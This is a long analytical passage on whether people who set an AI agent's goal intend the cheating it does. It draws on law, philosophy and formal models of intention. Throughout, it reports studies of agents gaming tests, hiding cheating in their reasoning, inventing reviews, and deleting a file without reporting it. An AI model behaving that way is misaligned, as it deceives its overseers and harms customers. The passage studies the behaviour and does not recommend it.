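A critic might say that a person who chooses a reward also chooses whatever maximises it. This is most plausible for developers. In training, a developer repeatedly rewards high-scoring behaviour without looking at most of it. Developers use this method because they don't know in advance which behaviour will score best and want the training to find it. Similarly, a diner who orders the chef's choice has little basis for complaining that they didn't ask for fish, because they left the decision to the chef.

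This argument has some merit, since a developer who wants whatever scores best has accepted many surprises. But even an order for whatever the chef chooses has limits. If the chef sends out an empty plate, the diner can fairly say they didn't order that.

The argument also assumes that if a person intends one thing, they intend everything it turns out to involve. Oedipus intended to marry Jocasta, who was his mother, but he did not intend to marry his mother. Similarly, a developer may intend the boat to get the highest possible score without intending it to circle a lagoon, even if circling is how to get that score, because to intend the circling they would first have to recognise that it leads to the score.

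OpenAI's researchers used the score as a sign that the boat was racing well, and probably did not want the highest score for its own sake. Similarly, a cook who uses a thermometer to tell when a roast is done would not be satisfied with a reading of 60°C if somebody got it by holding the thermometer over a candle.

The words of an instruction don't settle what the person intends either. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines that someone is told "Show the children a game" and teaches them to gamble with dice. The person who gave the order objects that they didn't mean that sort of game. Wittgenstein asks whether they must have thought of dice and ruled them out when they gave the order. It seems clear that they need not have. The shop owner can likewise say truthfully that they didn't mean early bookings, even if they had never thought of them.

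What a person means also depends on the situation. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent asked to prove a theorem may be helping if it looks up an existing proof, but in a job interview that would be cheating, even if the interviewer doesn't say so. Wording can still make a large difference. In an earlier chess test, agents asked to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms" often cheated. Cheating fell sharply when *CheatBench* instead asked for a demonstration of "chess ability with other players". Some of the earlier cheating may have come from reasonable readings of an unclear request.

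Sometimes the specifier has not decided what they want. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered programming tests so that they contradicted the written specification. Its loosest prompt told agents to follow the specification and pass all the tests, which was impossible. A real programmer who wrote that prompt would assume that the tests and the specification agreed. If they didn't, there might be no fact about which the programmer wanted more, at least until somebody asked. By contrast, almost any owner of the shop would say at once that they wanted the profit to be real.

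### Getting the described result by an unplanned route

A person can get exactly what they wanted without having brought it about intentionally. In *Freedom to Act* (1973), Donald Davidson imagines a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and realises that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought horrifies him so much that his hands shake and he lets go. His desire and belief caused the result he wanted, but he did not drop the man intentionally.

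Davidson also discusses a man who shoots at someone and misses. The noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. This case is closer to delegation because the man acts on his plan before it goes wrong. Philosophers call both cases deviant causal chains.

The cases show that we can't tell what someone intended just by matching the outcome to a description of what they wanted. The owner wanted a higher figure and got one, but may not have intended it to rise in this way.

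They don't show much more than that. The man with the gun gets the death he wanted, but the shop owner doesn't get the better business they wanted. The shop would be a real deviant chain if, for example, a bank saw the inflated figure and offered the owner a cheaper loan, and the saving on interest made the business more profitable. The owner would then have what they wanted, but by luck and by a route they never planned, and it would be odd to credit them with bringing about the saving intentionally.

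Causing a result in an unplanned way also doesn't excuse having a bad goal. The man with the gun still tried to kill someone. The owner is innocent because they had no bad goal.

Delegation also makes it harder to say when a route lies outside the plan, since people who use an agent often hope it will think of something they wouldn't. The Law Commission mentions a match in which AlphaGo, an AI system that plays the board game Go, adopted a strategy that baffled expert observers and later proved sound. Its developers had not planned that strategy, but they wanted AlphaGo to win by playing well, and it did. The boat's strategy in the lagoon was no more surprising, but it counts as gaming because the boat never finished the race.

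### Three people who set the same goal

An owner who had no idea that the agent might book orders early did not intend it to do so, as with the invented reviews, though they may have been careless. OpenAI's researchers had some excuse for their surprise in 2016. Developers have less excuse now that Gray Swan publishes cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. But even experts can miss the particular method an agent will use. METR tried its tasks on people and AI agents to make the tasks robust to cheating, and o3 still found ways to cheat.

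Suppose the owner discovers the early bookings in April and starts the agent again with the same prompt. The owner can no longer claim not to have foreseen more early bookings. If the agent always both finds real savings and books orders early, the early bookings are now an ordinary side effect. Like the rival's lost sales, they are intended under the 1993 wording but not by Duff's test. If the agent only sometimes books orders early, the owner has taken a risk, and was reckless if taking it was unreasonable.

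Someone who sets an agent's goal can have good reason to keep a measure they know is flawed, because the fixes may cause other problems. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from coding agents, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also did worse on ordinary tasks. When Zhao and colleagues made the visible tests more thorough, the gap between pass rates on visible and hidden tests fell from 35 percentage points to 9 on a database task but grew by 25 points on a compiler task. The choice also depends on who the gaming hurts. A business owner who reads an inflated figure and knows to discount it harms nobody, but may mislead a bank if they show it the same figure.

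In the last case, a manager runs the shop for the owner and receives a bonus based on the quarterly figure. The manager chooses that figure as the agent's goal because it is easy to inflate. If the agent books orders early, it does what the manager hoped it would. The manager directly intends the inflation as a means to the bonus, even if they left the method to the agent. Their plan would have failed if the agent had found only honest improvements too small to earn the bonus.

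Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues define gaming as a high-scoring action that the model's developers or users did not intend. If the manager is the user, the agent hasn't gamed the manager's goal, since it gave the manager what they wanted. It missed only the purpose of the shop's owner, who wanted the bonus scheme to encourage real profit. So whether an action is gaming can depend on whose purpose we consider.

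The manager and the owner who restarts the agent may write the same prompt and expect the same result. We can tell them apart by asking what each would do if someone offered a better measure, such as profit over the whole year, at no extra cost. The owner would gladly accept it, while the manager would probably look for a reason to refuse.

### Telling the agent not to cheat

A ban on cheating should change the specifier's expectations more for some agents and wordings than for others. METR added several such instructions to a task for o3, and they made almost no difference. Zhong and colleagues found that a stricter prompt cut cheating by GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, from 92% to 1% on one set of short programming problems, but only from 66% to 54% on a set of larger ones.

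Telling an agent what to do when the measure and the purpose conflict seems to help. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave seven models programming tasks with a test that contradicted the specification, and five of the models cheated in most of their runs. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the specification took priority, none of the seven cheated in 280 further runs. That suggests the models had been unsure which instruction came first, but this doesn't fully excuse them, because an honest contractor would have mentioned the contradiction. In the main experiment, the three models that cheated in almost every run noticed the contradiction in their reasoning but clearly reported it only 27% of the time.

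Letting the agent stop without meeting the goal can help too. When Zhong and colleagues let models stop and ask for a human, GPT-5's cheating on the larger problems fell from 54% to 9%. A shop owner could similarly tell the agent to say so if it finds no real way to raise profit.

A specifier can also accidentally encourage gaming by describing how they will judge the work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, forbade agents to cheat on a faulty test. When the instructions also said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. The sentence was true, and someone could easily write it without wanting agents to cheat.

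For a developer, the ban and the reward may pull in opposite directions. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes training models with a reward that they could get by cheating. Prompts that forbade cheating delayed and reduced it, but did not prevent it, and the models often disguised it in their written reasoning. A developer who forbids a behaviour while continuing to reward it may sincerely not want it. But once they have seen results like these, the ban is no longer a good reason to expect that it won't happen. (Smith's exception for results that a person acts to avoid would not obviously help, since the developer runs the training to get a capable model, not to prevent cheating.)

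The manager with the bonus could also add "do not cheat" to the prompt so that they can cite it later. If they chose those words because they expected the agent to ignore them, they still intend the inflated figure.

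## Failures that are rare in one run and near-certain over many

If tests show that an agent misbehaves in a small share of its runs, a developer whose agent runs thousands of times a day can be virtually certain that it will misbehave for somebody, even though it will probably behave well for any particular customer. A shop owner who starts the agent once may still reasonably hope that it won't cheat. If the *Woollin* test applied outside murder, a literal reading might imply that nearly every company that releases an agent obliquely intends some misbehaviour.

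### From one run to a thousand

Let p be the chance that an agent misbehaves in one run, and n the number of runs. The chance that it behaves well every time is (1 − p)^n, so

P(at least one case) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Number of runs | p = 0.8% | p = 8.0% | p = 62.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 8.0% | 62.8% |
| 10 | 7.7% | 57% | over 99.99% |
| 100 | 55% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 99.97% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

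The formula assumes that the runs are independent and that p is the same in each. Runs of the same model may not be independent, because copies of a model tend to make the same mistake in the same situation. Suppose 1,000 customers all set the same task, and the agent either always cheats on it or never does. If there is a 0.8% chance that it always cheats, the chance of at least one case of cheating in 1,000 runs is only 0.8%. The runs are closer to independent when a developer's customers set many different tasks.

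The developer may also be unsure what p is. Suppose it thinks the true rate is equally likely to be zero or 1.6%. The average is 0.8%, but the chance of at least one case is about 50% over 1,000 runs and still about 50% over a million. So the developer expects many cases on average but isn't virtually certain that any will occur.

### What test results tell a developer

The rates in the table come from tests of real models. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one example, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file that another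 team was still using and finished without reporting it.

These rates may be higher than in ordinary use, because Gray Swan wrote the scenarios to find out whether agents would cheat, and many everyday jobs may offer less opportunity. If only one job in 50 resembled the scenarios, and GPT-6.2 Astra never cheated on the others, it would cheat in 0.016% of runs. The chance that it cheated at least once in 1,000 runs would then be about 15%.

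An average can also hide large differences between tasks. An agent that cheated in 20% of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would average 0.8%, but it would cheat much more often than that for a customer whose work resembled that one scenario.

Even tests of similar tasks can find very different rates of cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) mentions two earlier audits of a cybersecurity benchmark. One found cheating in 0.3% of logs, and the other found it in 3.4% of successful runs. When Kouremetis tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited each run individually, 37.1% of the passes under the basic instructions involved cheating. Some of the gap arises because the first figure is a share of all runs, while the other two are shares of successful runs.

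Test rates could also make an agent look safer than it is. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the concern that such a model may behave worse when more is at stake. There is some evidence for this. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), describes Anthropic research from August in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

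User reports can't supply the missing rate either. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving, but nobody has verified them, and the site has no count of the runs that went well. Still, a developer who reads them would find it hard to believe that the true rate is zero, and even a very low rate makes at least one case nearly certain for a popular agent. If an agent misbehaves once in 100,000 runs and customers run it a million times, the chance of at least one case is about 99.995%. The exact rate matters much more for the number of cases, which would be about 10 in this example and about 8,000 at a rate of 0.8%.

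A person can also know that some misbehaviour will occur without knowing that anyone will suffer serious harm. An AI classifier labelled about 41% of the incidents on the site as negligible and 3.4% as severe.

### The builder and the boy with the chair

The legal scholar Kenneth Simons discusses this kind of foresight in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012). A driver who sees a man lying in the road and drives on has individualised knowledge, because the driver knows this act will very probably harm this man. A builder starting a large project has statistical knowledge, knowing from past accidents that some worker will die, but not which one, when or how. Simons thinks the driver is usually much more to blame, and that the law is broadly right to treat the two differently.

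The distinction matters in American tort law, which covers civil claims for injuries and other wrongs and treats a person as intending a result they know is "substantially certain". In *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), a five-year-old boy moved a chair just before a woman sat down, and she fell and broke her hip. The Washington Supreme Court sent the case back to the trial judge to decide whether the boy had known with substantial certainty that she would try to sit where the chair had been. If he had, he could be liable even if he hadn't wanted to hurt her. The judge found that he had known, and she won.

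Applied literally, the same test would make the builder an intentional wrongdoer. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's influential summary of American law, avoids this by requiring the defendant to know that the harm is substantially certain to reach a particular victim, or someone in a small class of potential victims within a localised area. The *Restatement* says that the owner of a high-rise under construction, a railway company and a knife manufacturer can all predict injuries with confidence, but do not cause them intentionally.

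A federal court in Maryland had taken a similar view in *Shaw v. Brown & Williamson* (1997). A lorry driver who developed lung cancer after sharing a cab with a smoker sued the cigarette company for battery, which requires intentional contact. The court dismissed the battery claim because the company knew only that smoke would reach some non-smokers, not that it would reach any particular one.

Other decisions are harder to reconcile with this limit. In *Bradley v. American Smelting* (1985), a copper smelter's tall chimney spread tiny metal particles over a wide area, including an island about four miles away. The Washington Supreme Court held that the company had the intent required for trespass because it had to know that the particles would land somewhere, though the landowners still had to prove substantial damage. The company's knowledge looks a lot like statistical knowledge, although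 the case concerned land, not bodily injury.

Under the *Restatement*'s limit, a developer with millions of customers would not intend the harm its agent does to a few of them. The answer could be different if the developer sold the agent to a single firm, knowing that the firm would run it on its payroll 1,000 times and that each error would leave one of its 40 employees unpaid. The potential victims would then be a small class, and the developer might have a list of their names.

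### Why we excuse the builder

One reason to excuse the builder is that the project may be worth the risk. In the 1930s, American bridge builders expected, as a rule of thumb, one worker to die for every million dollars spent. The Golden Gate Bridge cost about $35 million, which meant 35 expected deaths. The builders hung a safety net under the deck that saved 19 men, and 11 workers died. It would be absurd to treat these builders like people who had decided to kill 11 men.

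But a good reason for running a risk doesn't change what the builder knows. A builder who refuses to pay for nets knows just as well that workers will die, and is much more to blame. Justification explains much of why we hesitate to condemn a builder who has a good reason, but not why statistical knowledge shouldn't count as knowledge.

Not knowing who will die doesn't seem to make someone less culpable if he is sure that somebody will. Suppose a factory worker hides some poison from the police by emptying it into one of 10,000 jars of jam, then lets the jars go to shops all over the country. He wants nobody to be hurt, but he is sure that whoever opens the jar will die. Although each buyer's risk is tiny, an English jury could find that he intended to kill, because murder doesn't require the killer to know the victim's identity. The *Restatement*'s limit would seem to exclude him, which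 suggests that the limit is too simple.

Unlike the jam buyers, the builder's workers know the work is dangerous and are paid for it. That may be a good reason to treat the builder more gently, if the workers had a real choice. The same reason applies to some of an agent's users, but not to strangers like the people the Qwen agent billed for work they hadn't ordered.

A better explanation may be that the factory worker does one thing that is almost certain to kill, while most people with statistical knowledge do many things that are each fairly safe. A surgeon who loses one patient in 100 can be 99.3% sure of losing at least one over 500 operations. She doesn't intend any of those deaths, and it would be strange if she began to intend them by staying in the job. She decides separately whether to operate on each patient, and each one will probably live.

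The developer's position is less clear. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that let others run it on their own computers, is a single act that the developer can't take back. A company that hosts its model can withdraw it, so we could say it decides each day to continue. But if customers run the agent 1,000 times a day and the failure rate is 0.8%, the chance of at least one failure each day is 99.97%. Each act would be fairly safe only if we counted every run as a separate act, and the company usually makes no decision about individual runs.

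The Law Commission's 1993 wording has the same difficulty. If the developer's purpose is for a particular run to go well, success doesn't include misbehaviour. If the purpose is to make a popular product, success means a huge number of runs, and some misbehaviour will follow in the ordinary course of events.

The comparison with the surgeon is therefore a weaker defence for a large developer than it may seem. The developer knows that the release will lead to misbehaviour, and we can say this without claiming that it intends any particular case. Whether the law should call this oblique intention depends mostly on the legal consequences of the label. If it carried the same liability as deliberate wrongdoing, regardless of benefits and precautions, careful builders and railway companies would be liable along with careless developers.

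### Whether the distinction rewards harm at scale

One objection is that companies could avoid a finding of intention by harming more people. A firm would intend the harm if it was certain to harm one known customer, but not if it was certain to harm 8,000 unknown customers out of a million. The smelter's tall chimney illustrates this problem because it spread the same pollution more thinly over more people's land.

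Defenders of the distinction can reply that recklessness covers the unjustified cases. A developer who knows the rate is aware of the risk, so the dispute would be about whether it was reasonable to take it. If an easy change would reduce misbehaviour from 8.0% to 0.8%, the developer would need a very good reason to leave it out, because doing so would cause about 72,000 extra cases in a million runs.

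Developers can't always easily tell which precautions work. When Kouremetis gave models stricter instructions against cheating, the overall rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more. A developer who added such instructions without testing them might increase the agent's cheating.

Under the *Model Penal Code*, a reckless killing is murder if it shows extreme indifference to human life. But prosecutors may find it hard to persuade a jury that a company's risk was unjustified. Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide over the Pinto's fuel tank after three teenagers died in a burning Pinto there in 1978. The jury acquitted the company.

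The reply is weakest for wrongs that require intention or knowledge, as fraud often does. If an agent deceives 8,000 customers, the developer may have been reckless about the deception without committing fraud. Legislators could create an offence of recklessly releasing a dangerous agent. This seems better than widening the meaning of intention to cover every company that knows its accident figures.

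### The user who runs the agent once

If an agent has a 0.8% chance of cheating in a run, a shop owner who runs it once is far from virtually certain that it will cheat. Even at 62.8%, cheating is only more likely than not. The owner could be reckless, particularly if a safer agent was available at a similar price, but would not obliquely intend the cheating under English law.

But if the owner runs the agent once a day, at a rate of 0.8% per run, the chance of at least one case is about 95% after a year and 99.7% after two. An owner who has never heard of Gray Swan's figures doesn't have the developer's knowledge. An owner who does know the rate also knows who is likely to suffer, because the potential victims are mostly the shop's own customers. If the shop serves a few dozen regulars in one village, the owner's potential victims may be closer to the *Restatement*'s "small class" than the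 developer's are, although the developer's agent will harm far more people.

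## Formal definitions of intention, applied to the human and to the agent

Bratman and Duff test what a person intends by asking how the person would respond if things had turned out differently. Computer scientists have turned this kind of question into a calculation, partly so that they can ask it about machines, but they have not agreed on a single definition of intention. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, notes that a standard textbook called defining intention formally "the road to hell". But two of the best-known definitions share an idea simple enough to apply to the shop owner.

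### The burned garage

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, represent a choice as a diagram. A square stands for the decision, circles for events it may affect, and a diamond for utility, a number that measures how good the outcome is for the decision-maker. An arrow means that one thing influences another.

In their example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance money. The fire also destroys Alice's car, as he knew it would. The diagram has two branches:

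burn the garage → insurance payment → Bob's utility

burn the garage → Alice's car destroyed

The second branch stops at the car because Bob doesn't care what happens to it.

To test whether Bob intended a result, suppose it would happen even if he made a different choice. If the other choice would then be at least as good for him, he intended the result. Suppose the payment is worth 100 to Bob and the garage is worth 60, so the fire leaves him 40 better off. If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, leaving the garage alone would leave him 100 better off, and he would have no reason to burn it. He therefore intended to get the payment. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, leaving the garage alone would still gain him nothing, so he would still start the fire. He therefore did not intend to destroy the car.

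We can add a circle for the destruction of the garage, between the decision and the payment. Bob would rather keep his garage, but if it were going to burn down anyway and the insurer would pay, he would be 40 better off not lighting a match. So he intended to destroy it as a means of getting the payment.

Ward and colleagues prove that, under their definition, someone can intend a result only if arrows lead from the decision to the result and from the result to the utility. The car fails this condition. They say they are defining direct intention, so a side effect that Bob doesn't care about is unintended, however certain it is.

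Their work builds on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. That paper deals with people who have several reasons for acting. Louis plants a bomb at a table because he wants both of the people having lunch there dead. If one of them were going to die anyway, he would still plant it to kill the other, so a test that guaranteed one death at a time would find that he intended neither. The definition therefore looks for a set of results that together remove the reason for the choice. If *a* is the chosen action, *b* an alternative and *S* the set of results, the condition is

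U(*a*) ≤ U(*b*, with *S* fixed as *a* would make it)

where U is expected utility according to the person's own beliefs. The set must also be minimal, which means that no smaller part of it would be enough. Otherwise irrelevant results could be added to the set and count as intended.

### Ashton's definitions

Ashton starts from criminal law instead. An actor directly intends a result if they could have done something else, can observe or infer the result, believe their action could cause it, and aim at it. The actor also intends, as a means, any result of their actions that is necessary for something they directly intend.

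The word "necessary" causes the same difficulty as in Kant's principle. An agent can raise profit without fake reviews, so on a strict reading, one that invents them to attract buyers does not intend them as a means. The test in the garage example avoids this difficulty because it depends on why the actor chose the step, not on whether another would have worked.

Ashton's definition of aiming was also too broad at first. It allowed a court to infer an aim whenever some other action would have been less likely to cause the result. Under that clause, the bomber of the insured aircraft would directly intend the crew's deaths, because not planting the bomb would have been less likely to kill them. Ashton later dropped the clause.

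Oblique intention depends on two probabilities, both judged by the actor's own estimates:

P(side effect | action)

P(side effect | action and intended result)

The actor obliquely intends the side effect if either probability is close to 1. The first condition resembles the *Woollin* test. The second resembles the Law Commission's 1993 wording and covers the bomber with the unreliable timer. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) replaces "close to 1" with a threshold C and leaves its value open.

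Because either probability is enough, this definition is broader than the 1993 wording and would count the patient's death in a nearly hopeless operation as intended. Ashton therefore adds an exception, like Smith's, for any result opposite to what the actor is trying to achieve.

Neither probability depends on utility, so a court can apply the definition without knowing how much the bomber wanted the money or regretted the deaths. For the first probability, the court needs to know only that he was trying to achieve something, not what it was. Direct intention is much harder to calculate, because the test requires assigning utilities to situations that could never happen. For example, Ashton asks whether the bomber should get the utility of an insurance payment in a world where the insurer pays but no plane has exploded.

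Leaving out utility also makes trivial results count as obliquely intended. In Ashton's example, the bomber could have gone shopping instead, so he obliquely intends not to go shopping, which Ashton admits is slightly strange.

### Three owners who write the same prompt

Suppose the shop owner can write either of two prompts. The broad prompt is only "raise this quarter's profit", and it produces £8,000 of honest profit. The narrow prompt lists the methods the agent may use, and it produces £8,500. The agent invents reviews only under the broad prompt, and they add £2,000 to the profit.

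The first owner foresees the reviews and wants the extra money. The broad prompt is worth 80 + 20 = 100 to this owner and the narrow one is worth 85, so the owner chooses the broad one. If the same reviews would appear whichever prompt the owner wrote, the narrow prompt would be worth 85 + 20 = 105, and the owner would choose it. This satisfies the published condition, since 100 ≤ 105. The set is also minimal, because with nothing guaranteed the owner prefers the broad prompt, 100 to 85. The owner therefore intends the reviews, although the prompt doesn't include them.

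The other two owners choose the broad prompt because it saves them effort worth 10. The second owner is sure that the agent will invent reviews but gives them no weight, perhaps expecting to refund any money they bring in. The broad prompt is worth 80 + 10 = 90 to this owner, and the narrow one is worth 85. If the reviews were guaranteed under either prompt, the narrow prompt would still be worth 85 and the owner would still choose the broad one, so the owner does not directly intend the reviews. If the saved effort were guaranteed instead, the narrow prompt would be worth 95 and the owner would switch to it, so the owner does intend to save effort. But the owner knows that the reviews are practically certain to follow from the broad prompt, so by Ashton's definition the owner obliquely intends them.

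The third owner has the same figures, 90 and 85, but has no idea that the agent might invent reviews. This owner's diagram either has no circle for invented reviews or gives them a probability of about zero, so the owner intends them neither directly nor obliquely.

| Owner | Broad prompt | Narrow prompt | Narrow prompt if the reviews came anyway | Are the reviews intended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
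| Foresees them and wants the gain | 100 | 85 | 105 | Yes, directly |
| Foresees them and gives them no weight | 90 | 85 | 85 | Only obliquely |
| Does not foresee them | 90 | 85 | Not considered | No |

The difference between the first two owners matters more when the reviews are uncertain. If the agent invents reviews in only 30% of runs, the broad prompt is worth 80 + (0.3 × 20) = 86 to the first owner, who still chooses it. If the same 30% chance of reviews were guaranteed under either prompt, the narrow prompt would be worth 91, so the first owner still directly intends the reviews. The second owner no longer obliquely intends them, because neither of Ashton's probabilities is close to 1, but may be reckless. If the chance of reviews fell below 25%, the first owner would do better with the narrow prompt.

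### The owner with two reasons

Many owners who expected fake reviews would probably be glad of both the money and the saved effort. For such an owner, the broad prompt is worth 80 + 20 + 10 = 110. Guaranteeing the reviews raises the narrow prompt to 105, and guaranteeing the saved effort raises it to 95. Neither guarantee alone brings it up to 110, but both together raise it to 115. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, this owner therefore intends both.

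That may seem harsh, because the owner would have chosen the broad prompt, by 90 to 85, even if the agent never invented anything. Ashton describes another test, adapted from earlier work by Kleiman-Weiner and others, in which the result is ruled out instead of guaranteed. If the person would still make the same choice, they did not intend the result. By this test, the owner with two reasons did not intend the reviews. The first owner still did, because that owner would switch to the narrow prompt if the reviews could not happen, since 80 is less than 85.

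But ruling results out one at a time can miss results that a person intended. Ashton imagines a bomber with two insurance policies, either of which would make the crime worthwhile. If one insurer refused to pay, he would still plant the bomb for the other's money, so under this test he intends neither payment. This seems worse than being harsh on an owner who welcomed fake reviews.

The guaranteeing test has a different weakness. Suppose the reviews bring in only 4, and the owner welcomes that too. The broad prompt is then worth 94, and guaranteeing the saved effort alone raises the narrow prompt to 95. That removes the owner's reason for choosing the broad prompt, so under this test the owner does not intend the reviews. The result changes once the gain from the reviews passes 5, which is how much more honest profit the narrow prompt earns. An owner's attitude to fake reviews is unlikely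 to change at exactly that point.

### The agent's choice

The same test gives a simpler answer for the agent. Once it has the broad prompt, it decides whether to invent reviews, and we can take its utility to be the profit. Inventing reviews earns 100 and staying honest earns 80. If the extra sales came anyway, staying honest would also earn 100 and the agent would have no reason to invent the reviews, so in this formal sense it intends them.

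A trained system may not have the beliefs this requires. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers agents that learn which actions earn rewards without learning to predict what those actions will do. Training makes rewarded actions more common, which looks a little like acting on a belief that they work. But the paper concedes that calling this a "belief" may stretch the word too far.

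Ward and colleagues avoid this problem by changing the situation so that a result is already guaranteed, then checking whether the agent behaves differently. One agent was trained on the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the far right of the level. When experimenters put the coin in front of the agent, it still went to the right-hand end, so getting the coin had not been its reason for going there. A second agent, trained with coins in many different places, did change course to collect them.

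Someone could test the shop's agent in a similar way by telling it that the products already have many excellent reviews. If it then stopped inventing reviews, that would suggest it had been inventing them to increase sales.

With language models, though, an extra sentence can change more than the experimenter meant it to. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to translate instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. The new sentence may have made the model more responsive to the text's subject, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Either is more plausible than the naive reading of the test, which is that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. The shop's agent might similarly stop inventing reviews because the word "reviews" triggered a rule against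 fake ones.

### How the drawing affects the answer

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that whether someone counts as intending a harm can depend on which circles the diagram has. Suppose a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can pull a lever to send it round a loop, where hitting one man will stop it before it reaches the five. If the diagram has separate circles for hitting the man and for his death, and the hitting stops the trolley, then the person who pulls the lever intends to hit him but not to kill him. If it has a single circle for his death, and his death stops the trolley, then the person intends his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the second diagram suits someone who can't imagine hitting the man without killing him. This is the problem of closeness again, and the mathematics doesn't solve it, because someone has to draw the diagram first.

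Sometimes the facts favour one drawing. Fake reviews sell things because customers believe them, so the deception of customers belongs on the path between the reviews and the sales, and the first owner intends it. This is true even though the owner's lawyer might put the deception on a side branch, like Alice's car, and say that the owner intended only the reviews.

The answer also depends on which alternative we compare the action with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that will impress his girlfriend instead of one with the same salary that would have pleased his parents. If we compare taking the job with not working, he intends both to earn the salary and to impress her, but if we compare it with taking the other job, he intends only to impress her, since he would earn the salary either way.

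This can reverse the verdict on the owner for whom the reviews are worth only 4. Suppose the owner could have added "no fake reviews" to the broad prompt with almost no effort, and the agent would have obeyed. The prompt with the ban is worth 90, against 94 for the one the owner wrote, but it would also be worth 94 if the reviews came anyway. The reviews are therefore the only reason to leave out the ban, so the owner now intends them. This seems the fairer comparison if the owner considered a ban and decided against it, but it is harder to justify if the idea never occurred to them.

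The diagram must also represent the beliefs of the person whose intention is in question. The agent's developer might draw a circle for invented reviews because its tests had found them, but that would not show that the third owner intended them. Ward and colleagues prove that a person can intend a result only if they believe their decision causes it.

Blame need not follow the same beliefs. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the warning that came with it, and they would judge the doctor by the probabilities that the warning would have supplied. They define blame for a harm, compared with some alternative, as

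(increase in the probability of harm) × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

where N controls how far cost counts as an excuse, and a larger N makes it a weaker one. Let N be 100. The broad prompt raises the probability of invented reviews from 0 to 1, and the narrow prompt costs 10 more in effort, so the second owner's blame is 1 × (100 − 10)/100 = 0.9. On the third owner's actual beliefs the increase is zero, and so is the blame. But if the third owner ought to have known how such agents behave, we can put in the probability they should have had, and their blame is also 0.9. The two owners can therefore be equally to blame for reviews that only one of them obliquely intended.

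### What the agent's intention says about the owner

Suppose investigators rerun the agent and establish that it invented the reviews to increase sales. This rules out a simple malfunction, but it doesn't tell them which of the three owners wrote the prompt. The agent received the same prompt from each and made the same calculation, so the finding is equally likely for all three. To tell them apart, investigators need to know what each owner expected and what they would have done if the reviews had been unavailable or had come anyway.

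The finding is stronger evidence about an owner who had it beforehand. Ashton argues that intention in an algorithm does not establish intention in its owner, but may be useful evidence of it, because an accepted test would make it harder for owners to say they didn't know what their algorithm was doing. If the owner ran such a test before starting the agent and saw it invent reviews, the result is good evidence of foresight. If the owner avoided the test because they suspected the answer, that may support a case of wilful blindness. If nobody ran the test until after the customers complained, the result is almost no evidence of what the owner had in mind.

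A more general measure of how purposeful an agent is would help even less. In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose scoring AI systems from 0 to 4 on each of five features: purpose, foresight, initiative, persistence and coherence. The average is meant to show how much oversight a system needs, though they have not yet validated it. They don't think a high score transfers responsibility to the system, but they worry that nobody will be responsible, because the developer may lack the state of mind the law requires and the user may be too far from the decisions. A high score could even weaken the inference from the agent's intention to the owner's, because the owner has less to plan when the system does more of the planning.

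A court could still treat the agent's intention as the owner's. *The Phantom Agent*, a law article, argues that legal intent has never been a simple report of what was in someone's mind, and that courts routinely infer it, impute it and sometimes resort to fictions. If so, attributing the agent's intention to its owner would not be entirely new. But the court would be deciding who should answer for the reviews, and it would be treating the third owner as if they had known what the second knew.

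*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies Ward's test to the design of a system, counting an outcome as intentional if causing it is the reason for the system's architecture. This has to mean the developer's reason, since an architecture has none. A developer who chose a training reward because it produced invented reviews and the sales they brought is in the position of the first owner. A developer who chose the same reward because it was cheaper to run is in the position of the second or third owner, depending on what their tests had already found.

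## How people delegate through goals, and whom observers blame

A prompt alone doesn't show whether the shop owner who wrote it was counting on fake reviews or had never thought of them. Experimenters can learn more about intent from a task in which cheating is the only way to earn more. In one such task, most people who could set a machine's goal moved it towards profit, although very few people cheated when they had to report the numbers themselves.

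### Reporting dice through a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) used a standard test of honesty in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point they reported. The true total was 35, so a participant who reported ten sixes would earn 60 cents instead of 35.

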